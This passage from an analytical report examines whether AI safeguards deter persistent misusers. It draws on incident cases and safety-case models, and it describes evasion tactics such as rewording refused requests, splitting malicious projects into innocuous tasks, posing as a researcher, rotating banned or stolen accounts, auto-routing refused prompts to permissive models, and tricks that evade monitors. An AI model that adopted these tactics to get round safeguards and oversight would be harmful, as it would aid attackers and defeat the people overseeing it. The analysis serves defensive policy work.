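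This partly reflects Anthropic's choice of cases, which it describes as its most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse. Someone who asks for help with a crime, gets refused and closes the window leaves nothing to investigate. If 10,000 people met a refusal, 9,500 gave up, and analysts wrote about 30 of the other 500, everyone in the published cases would have persisted even though 95% of those refused gave up.

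Larger samples don't solve the problem. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it picked accounts with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, which favours people who did a lot before the ban. No AI company appears to publish the share of refused users who try again or of banned users who come back.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that a warning can stop some people. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements aimed at people looking for services that knock websites offline. The advertisements warned that using such a service was a crime. Ben Collier and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Many customers of these services were young and had little skill, so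 this is weaker evidence about how warnings affect skilled attackers such as spies.

### Rewording the request

Rewording a refused request takes almost no effort, and it often worked for the people Anthropic caught. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After more prompting, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which included monitoring their movements and stopping them from filing petitions.

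Other people settled for less than they wanted. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used a version that relied on anonymous sources instead. Anthropic calls the request to name people the operation's most aggressive, so the refusal may have prevented serious harm even though the propaganda continued. An Istanbul technology company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude objected to a fabricated dossier.

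An operation can succeed despite a high refusal rate. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less well when the developer split the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The developer ended up with software that could record victims' keystrokes and take screenshots.

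A group in northern Yemen used similar tactics to get help with guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a working weapon. The refusals may have slowed the group down, but guided missiles are hard to build anyway.

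Experienced attackers may avoid refusals from the start. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a suspected state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign by passing its tasks off as defensive work. The campaign was highly automated, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every type of attacker it investigated. Free programs now reproduce much of it for anyone who downloads them.

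Even changing the stated purpose of a request can make a model much more likely to comply. In 2026, testers asked 27 models, most of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The testers asked each question only once, so people who kept trying would probably have succeeded more often.

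### Tumbler Ridge and the second account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for violating the company's policy on violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the attacker created a second ChatGPT account after being banned and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the second account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who signed up again, but found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

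According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI declined to answer questions about a banned user's second account, and it is unclear why the company took so long to find it. One lawsuit alleges that getting around the ban was as easy as following OpenAI's published advice on registering again. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and continue to refine their plans.

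The case shows that a ban alone can be a very small obstacle, even for someone without a criminal organisation behind them. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because O'Leary's letter does not describe what the attacker discussed on either account, and a person can plan a shooting without a chatbot's help.

OpenAI's most important decision may have been not to call the police, because a police visit could have made it harder for the attacker to get a gun, while the ban only made it harder to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning at the time but would report the same account under its current rules. According to OPB, the plaintiffs allege that the company's own investigators had found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, and that the public relations team overruled them. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*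 (Moon, 2026) reports that the province also sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

### Accounts in reserve

Organised groups plan for bans. Alibaba's distillation campaign used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The ban must have hindered Alibaba, but it did not end the campaign.

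Individuals can also keep replacing accounts, on a smaller scale. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 300 fake news stories supporting a political party. Once the software was set up, the operation ran mostly by itself, so replacing an account occasionally was little work.

Some attackers use accounts that belong to other people. A company that builds Claude into its software gets an API key, a secret code that identifies the company and lets Anthropic bill it. A French-speaking activist hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker mixed these requests with those of the keys' real owners, which made the misuse harder to notice. Cancelling a stolen key also interrupts service for the honest customer who depends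 on it.

Persistence doesn't always succeed. A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It stole some companies' keys to existing models but never reached the unreleased one. Extra accounts were no use, because no ordinary account had access to that model.

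### Switching to another model

People who can't get past the safeguards on a company's best model may settle for an older one. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks asking Claude about experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. They exchanged thousands of messages with the models, but Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. The safeguards reduced the uplift, although the researcher kept going.

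Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, behaved the same way when it tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards made the attempts less productive, and Zhipu eventually gave up on that model. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu had plenty of money and engineers, so this is good evidence that friction can change what even a capable organisation does. But the other American company then had to deal with the problem.

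Software can automate the switch to another model. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is not available. The platform's developer had added a fallback that sent prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The developer then extended the system to send biology prompts straight to more permissive models.

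The scientists using that platform may never have seen a refusal. Friction deters people partly because each obstacle gives them a moment to reconsider, and automatic switching removes that moment. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, and similar research can lead to better vaccines, but the same software would also work for people who intend harm.

Anthropic found malicious use of Fable or its Mythos models in only one of these operations, a case of distillation. This fits the idea that strong safeguards push misusers towards weaker models. However, the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months the cases cover, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

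In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. That is good news, but a company can't report the operations it missed. In several of these cases, the disruption was also just an account ban, and the people carried on elsewhere.

### The cheapest alternative

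Friction on one model deters less misuse when criminals can turn to a rival model or a human hacker for hire. Suppose a criminal could make $100,000 with the most capable model, or $70,000 with a rival that takes only $500 worth of effort to misuse. He would net $69,500 with the rival, so he would switch to it if getting past the most capable model's safeguards took more than $30,500 worth of effort.

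Once the friction passes that level, he switches to the rival model, and adding more friction affects only honest users. If the harm he does is proportional to what he earns, his victims then lose 30% less. If the rival model were just as capable, they would lose as much as before. The safeguards on the best model therefore prevent only the extra harm he could do with it compared with the rival. That rival could also be a leading model, since jailbreaking some leading models costs over a hundred times as much as jailbreaking others.

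This reasoning assumes that the criminal knows about the rival system and how easy it is to misuse. Zhipu's engineers compared several models before choosing one, but a man acting in a rage might know only ChatGPT.

### How long until open-weight models catch up?

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to take away from a banned user. In Anthropic's Mali case, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models on the service's own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant and ended Claude's help with the engineering.

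The lag of 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute measured for hacking in 2025 has since narrowed. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had just tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April on what appears to be the same task. If so, Kimi K3 still trailed a model more than three months older. Six months is a reasonable round figure for the current lag, though it varies by skill.

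The safeguards on open-weight models add little to this delay. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removal can make a model perform worse, and it is not publicly known how well the newest and largest models resist it. But people may not need to remove the safeguards at all, since Kimi K3's did not stop it from trying to develop exploits in the government tests.

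A model's size is a better obstacle for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. But someone with the right hardware could run a version without safeguards and sell access to it, and buyers would need only an account.

If open-weight models lag closed models by six months, the safeguards on closed models limit misuse of any given capability for about six months. Suppose a closed model gains a capability on January 1 that criminals could use to steal $10 million a month, and its safeguards prevent 60% of this theft. The safeguards save $6 million a month, or $36 million by July 1, when an open-weight model with the same capability appears. After that, they save almost nothing, however strong they are. If the lag were three months, they would save $18 million.

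The developer's safeguards are still useful after July 1, because the closed model has probably improved in the meantime. They always protect roughly the latest six months of progress. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the safeguards protect more, because more progress happens in six months.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. If a company fixes a flaw in its software during the six months, the software is permanently protected against that particular attack. Defending against a new disease usually takes much longer.

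Misuse of closed models can shorten the lag. Anthropic found that distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's reasoning, can help the weaker model gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. The weaker model does not inherit the stronger one's safeguards. If Anthropic's finding is right, making distillation slower and more expensive also delays the day when criminals can get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost every task.

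### Does misuse just move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, and their findings are more favourable to friction than these cases are. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published a review of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular place, such as better lighting, locks and cameras. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons they examined. In 27%, crime also fell in nearby places or in other ways that the measure did not target. Where they could measure displacement, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime. Later reviews of extra policing in high-crime streets have mostly reached similar conclusions.

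In a well-known example, West German police began fining motorcyclists on the spot in 1980 for riding without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds over the next six years, and car thefts rose only slightly. A thief who came across an unlocked motorcycle rarely had a helmet with him, and riding away without one would attract attention. Stealing a car takes different skills, so most would-be thieves apparently didn't steal a vehicle at all.

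This might not carry over to software. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to travel there and learn which houses are empty, but someone can paste a refused question into another chatbot in seconds. Two chatbots are also much more alike than a car and a motorcycle. Once someone has built an automatic fallback to another chatbot, switching takes no further effort. Methamphetamine may be a better comparison than street crime, because organised suppliers quickly replaced most of the supply that the pharmacy laws had cut off.

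But many of the people AI safeguards turn away also resemble those in the criminology studies. Crimes of opportunity depend on convenience, and a person who asks a chatbot about poison during an argument may not ask another chatbot once the argument is over. Displacement is probably least common among impulsive people and most common among people who misuse AI for a living or for a government.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how much the replacement model helps. In one hypothetical case, 40 out of 100 refused users give up and the other 60 move to a model that gives them half as much uplift. Total uplift falls by 70%, even though most users switched. In another, software automatically sends all 100 to a model that is 90% as helpful, and total uplift falls by only 10%. The bird flu researcher resembles the 60 who switched in the first case, and the chikungunya platform resembles the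 software in the second.

A single company can rarely tell whether a user it has refused or banned gave up or switched to a rival, because both look the same in its records. Anthropic had an unusually clear view of the chikungunya platform because the platform's developer had used Claude to write much of the code that sent the prompts elsewhere.

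## How should safeguards be built and judged if friction wears off?

A provider can't count the people who gave up trying to misuse its model, so it has to estimate how much harm its safeguards prevent. Safeguard tests usually measure the hours or dollars needed to get past them, such as the seven hours an expert needed to jailbreak one leading model in 2025. Whether seven hours is enough depends on how long people who want to misuse the model would keep trying.

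### From hours of testing to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

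The developer first has experts write a set of requests that such a person would make. Testers then try to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester fulfils over time. An answer scores 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. Testers keep their accounts when they break the rules, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

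The testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them for success, making sure they own no shares in the company, and letting them use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets.

The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates the harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R once without the AI model and once with the model and its safeguards, and the difference is the harm the release adds.

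Safeguards reduce R by making everything take longer. Suppose a project would take 20 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 100. A person would have the same chance of success after 120 days as they would have had after 20 without safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, novices make 50 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and anyone who gets 200 answers has a 10% chance of success.

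| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 60% | $300 million |
| Half a day to get past the safeguards for each answer | 120 | 6% | $30 million |
| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak | 30 | 50% | $250 million |

A single universal jailbreak undoes most of the protection because the novice pays for it only once.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar failure, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, because novices still had a lot of work to do. The developer in the example has promised to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, which would leave two months to spare. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 bypass in about 18 days, which would have met that deadline.

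The margin disappears when harm happens quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-ins typically took about 15 hours, so a month would be far too long to leave a hacking jailbreak open. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't work well for attacks that are fast or need only a few answers.

### Which numbers are guesses

Most of the inputs are expert guesses, including the number of attempts, the damage from each success, how long people persist, and their chance of success without AI. The chance of success with an unprotected model is based partly on judgement and partly on tests of the model's abilities. Only the time needed to get past the safeguards comes directly from testing them.

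The expected harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage, so if experts overestimate each by a factor of ten, the estimate will be a hundred times too high. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that AI increases the risk from seven of them, but recommends against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

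The model also leaves out the effect that matters most here, which is that a more capable AI should lead more people to try, and for longer. It uses the same number of attempts and the same distribution of persistence whether or not the AI is available. Suppose a better AI raises the chance of success in the example from 10% to 50%. If 6% of novices still persist for 120 days, expected harm rises from $30 million to $150 million. If the better odds lead 30% of them to persist, it rises to $750 million. Developers should therefore estimate persistence again for each new AI model, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

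Rough estimates can still be useful. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped develop the method, writes in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the method lets a developer set a threshold for how well its safeguards must work. Setting the threshold before testing makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever result it got was good enough.

### Rating a single jailbreak

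After release, the developer also has to decide how urgently to respond to each jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks in July 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four factors.

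| Factor | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts | Attackers could do the same with existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | Turning it into an attack takes a lot of effort and skill with AI |
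| Discoverability | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the rating is 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

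Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, so the rating in its Log4Shell example drops to 0 even though the AI model does the same thing as before.

A lower score means that the jailbreak adds less danger, but the world may not be safer. Log4Shell's score fell because security scanners began detecting it, which helps defenders. The score would fall just as far if somebody released an open-weight model that could find the flaw, but then attackers would have gained that ability permanently. Closing the jailbreak would no longer help much in either case, but defenders would urgently need another response only in the second.

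The discoverability score can also make a secret jailbreak look less serious than it is. If a trusted researcher reported a jailbreak that a state was already saving for its most valuable targets, the jailbreak would score 0 for discoverability, because nobody would know that the state had it too.

No one can judge a whole model from one jailbreak, either. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares a model vulnerable to ten minor variations of one jailbreak with a model vulnerable to ten unrelated jailbreaks. The second model is more exposed, and its developer would probably need many more fixes to protect it.

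### Making repetition dangerous

Repeated attempts usually help an attacker, but monitoring can reverse this if a single detection has lasting consequences. Suppose a monitor has only a 2% chance of flagging each dangerous request. If a person makes 100 such requests, the monitor has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of flagging at least one.

| Dangerous requests | Chance of detection at 2% each | Chance of detection at 5% each |
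|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.4% |

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes a system based on this arithmetic. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, and assumed that jailbreaks would remain possible. The company would remove biology data from its main model and offer a separate biology model to people who show a passport. Several different automated monitors would check requests to the biology model, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would permanently ban anyone caught planning an attack and report them to the FBI.

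Redwood calculates that if experts can read only one request in 1,000, and monitors pick out just 5% of an attacker's requests, the company would still catch 99.4% of attackers before they finish 100 requests. To test this system, teams of biologists and jailbreakers would try to get answers to about 50 varied questions about biological weapons without being noticed.

The calculation treats each request as an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic. Suppose half of attackers have a trick that always evades the monitors, and the monitors detect 4% of the other half's requests. The average detection rate per request is still 2%, but the chance of catching an attacker within 100 requests falls from 87% to 49%. Redwood proposes using monitors that differ from one another and are given different parts of the conversation, so that one trick is less likely to evade them all.

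Even reliable safeguards are likely to miss someone if enough people attack. If 200 people try and each has a 99.4% chance of being caught, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. Redwood suggests that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into users of its biology model should shut the model down or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Anonymous and pooled accounts weaken the proposal more, because detection may then lead only to the loss of an account. With a 2% detection rate, someone who makes 100 requests can expect about two detections. If his passport is on file, the first could lead the police to him. If he buys accounts under other people's names for $40 each, two detections cost him about $80 and he can carry on. If he uses a commercial relay, he might not even notice that an account was lost.

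Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker but did not tell the police.

Redwood expected cybercrime to need less reliable monitoring than biological weapons because it thought AI would mainly make hacking cheaper. Preventing $100 million in damage might then only require keeping criminals below about 100,000 requests, or $1,000 of damage per request. That figure looks too low now that a model can take over a well-defended simulated network from a single instruction. However, an agent takes many steps to carry out that instruction, and each step is another chance for the monitor to detect misuse, though the provider has to respond within hours.

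### Removing the capability

A jailbreak can't extract information that a model lacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists filtering the training data as one of the five main safeguards that developers use.

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from fairly small models. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. When they then trained these models on 300 million tokens of the missing material, the safeguard held up far better than others had. Filtering also did not make the models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. By comparison, removing the refusals from a model ten times the size cost less than $200 in 2023. Filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards that might still work after a developer publishes a model's parameters.

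But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an AI agent with a search engine might find it. A more capable model might also infer some of the missing information from the science it does know. Clymer and colleagues add that dangerous knowledge is often useful for legitimate work, so removing it may make the model worse for honest scientists. Developers can instead try to erase particular knowledge after training, but researchers have shown that current methods are fragile.

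Filtering is even less suited to preventing hacking. The skills needed to write secure software overlap heavily with those needed to break into it, and companies sell their models largely for programming. Redwood expected any useful general model to be able to help with cybercrime.

A developer can also withhold the whole model. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had released earlier models behind similar safeguards, so it apparently decided that the same amount of friction was no longer enough for a more capable model.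 The decision is more convincing than a statement of concern because delaying a product costs money.

The pause is a barrier for outsiders only until Anthropic releases the model or someone else offers an equally capable one. The pause also keeps the model from hospitals, programmers and people defending computer systems. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will encourage other companies to act responsibly, but none of them has to follow it. He describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

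Releasing a model only to vetted users is a compromise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates each release option by its expected harm relative to ordinary public access, which is set to 1. Restricted access rates below 1, and publishing the model's parameters can rate above 1 because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If public access would lead to $300 million of harm a year and vetted access were rated 0.05, vetting would reduce the harm to $15 million. These ratings are assumptions, though, and a good estimate would have to include stolen logins and dishonest employees.

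### Guarding the steps outside the model

Many attacks need something that a model can't supply, such as a chemical, a piece of DNA or a bank account. Controls on these work whichever AI model the attacker uses, so they keep working after an open-weight model catches up.

Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers used drug-discovery software to produce a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on a 2015 laptop. The researchers had built the software from publicly available code and data, so no AI company could have stopped them by banning an account. But someone who wanted to use such a list would still have to make one of the molecules, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders and cooperate with the police.

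For biological weapons, the equivalent is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA, and many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An honest biologist may hardly notice the screening, but it could stop someone who got every answer they wanted from a jailbroken model.

Screening has had serious gaps. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. AI can also make screening harder. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software had missed many toxin genes that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the genes most likely to work. As with cold medicine, one careless supplier could undo much of the others' work, so screening needs to cover nearly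 the whole market.

Later controls also tend to interfere less with honest people. When someone asks a language model to write an email, fraud is hard to distinguish from marketing, but an email provider can see that the same sender has contacted 50,000 strangers. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

But some harms have few later steps to guard. A hacker needs no laboratory, so the main obstacle after the AI model is the victim's security. With biological weapons, relying on a single check near the end is dangerous, because by then the attacker may have almost everything else.

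### Using the delay

If friction only slows attackers down, its value depends heavily on what defenders do in the meantime. For example, suppose a new hacking technique would let criminals steal $10 million a month, and defenders working at a steady rate could protect everyone in 12 months. If both groups start at the same time, losses fall from $10 million a month to zero over the year and total $60 million.

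Now suppose safeguards on AI models delay the criminals by six months. If the defenders start immediately, half the targets are safe before the first attack, and losses total $15 million. If the defenders wait until the attacks begin, losses still total $60 million but come six months later.

| Time needed to protect everyone | Losses prevented by a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% |
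| 12 months | 75% |
| 10 years | about 10% |

The last row is closer to the situation with biological weapons, since it takes years to build vaccine factories and improve the air in public buildings. Six months has some use there, but it can't be the main defence.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It recommends that governments and companies use this time to give defenders advanced AI and deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells advanced AI, but the argument is reasonable, because a flaw fixed before attackers find it does no harm.

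Even when companies find flaws faster, they have to test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something, and attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong. *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation* (Geller, 2026) describes a tool, introduced in November 2026, that can provide temporary protection during this testing. But even a long delay doesn't help a small hospital with nobody to install patches. A provider that justifies its safeguards by how long they delay attackers should therefore also check how many organisations have fixed their systems.

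### When a safeguard costs more than it saves

Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use can be written as a formula. They multiply two ratios:

(harm from all misuse ÷ value of all legitimate use) × (targetedness).

A safeguard has higher targetedness if it catches a larger share of misuse than of legitimate use, and if it reduces the harm of the misuse it catches by more than it reduces the value of the legitimate use it catches. When the product is above 1, the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes.

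Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, which would each do $1,000 of damage, and a million legitimate ones worth $2 each. A classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the legitimate ones. Half of the blocked misusers get what they want elsewhere, while blocked honest users lose a quarter of their requests' value because a weaker model answers instead. The classifier then prevents $450,000 of harm and costs honest users $15,000, a ratio of 30 to 1.

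Friction can wear off in two ways here. If attackers learn to evade the classifier until it blocks only 3% of harmful requests, it prevents $15,000 of harm, which equals its cost to honest users. If an open-weight model catches up, so that 95% of blocked misusers get what they want elsewhere, the classifier prevents $45,000 of harm and the ratio of harm prevented to cost falls to 3. If both happen, it prevents $1,500 of harm, a tenth of its cost.

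A safeguard that was clearly worthwhile at launch can later do more harm than good, even if nobody changes it. Providers tend to add restrictions after an incident, and they should be as willing to remove the ones that no longer help. They could review each restriction on a set date or whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

The formula is less useful for catastrophes. If one request in a billion might contribute to a pandemic, the average harm per request depends almost entirely on a guess about that one request. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability makes most sense when the potential harm is large, later controls are inadequate and the restriction can be well targeted. Biological weapons clearly meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet, as biologists learned from Fable 5's early blocks.

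The best mix of safeguards therefore depends on who the misuser is and what they want.

| Misuser and harm | Most suitable safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive person planning violence | Refusals, and staff who alert the police when necessary | May need little or no help from AI |
| Petty fraudster | Rate limits, fast bans, checks by banks and email providers | Cheaper AI makes small thefts profitable |
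| Criminal gang breaking into networks | Monitoring across accounts, fast fixes for jailbreaks, patched software | Open-weight models |
| Company copying a model | Identity checks, detection of linked accounts, legal penalties | Relays and foreign courts |
| Terrorist seeking a biological weapon | Filtered training data, vetted access, monitoring, DNA screening | A trained biologist may need only a few answers |
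| State | Withholding the model, and using the delay to strengthen defences | Can eventually build or steal its own |
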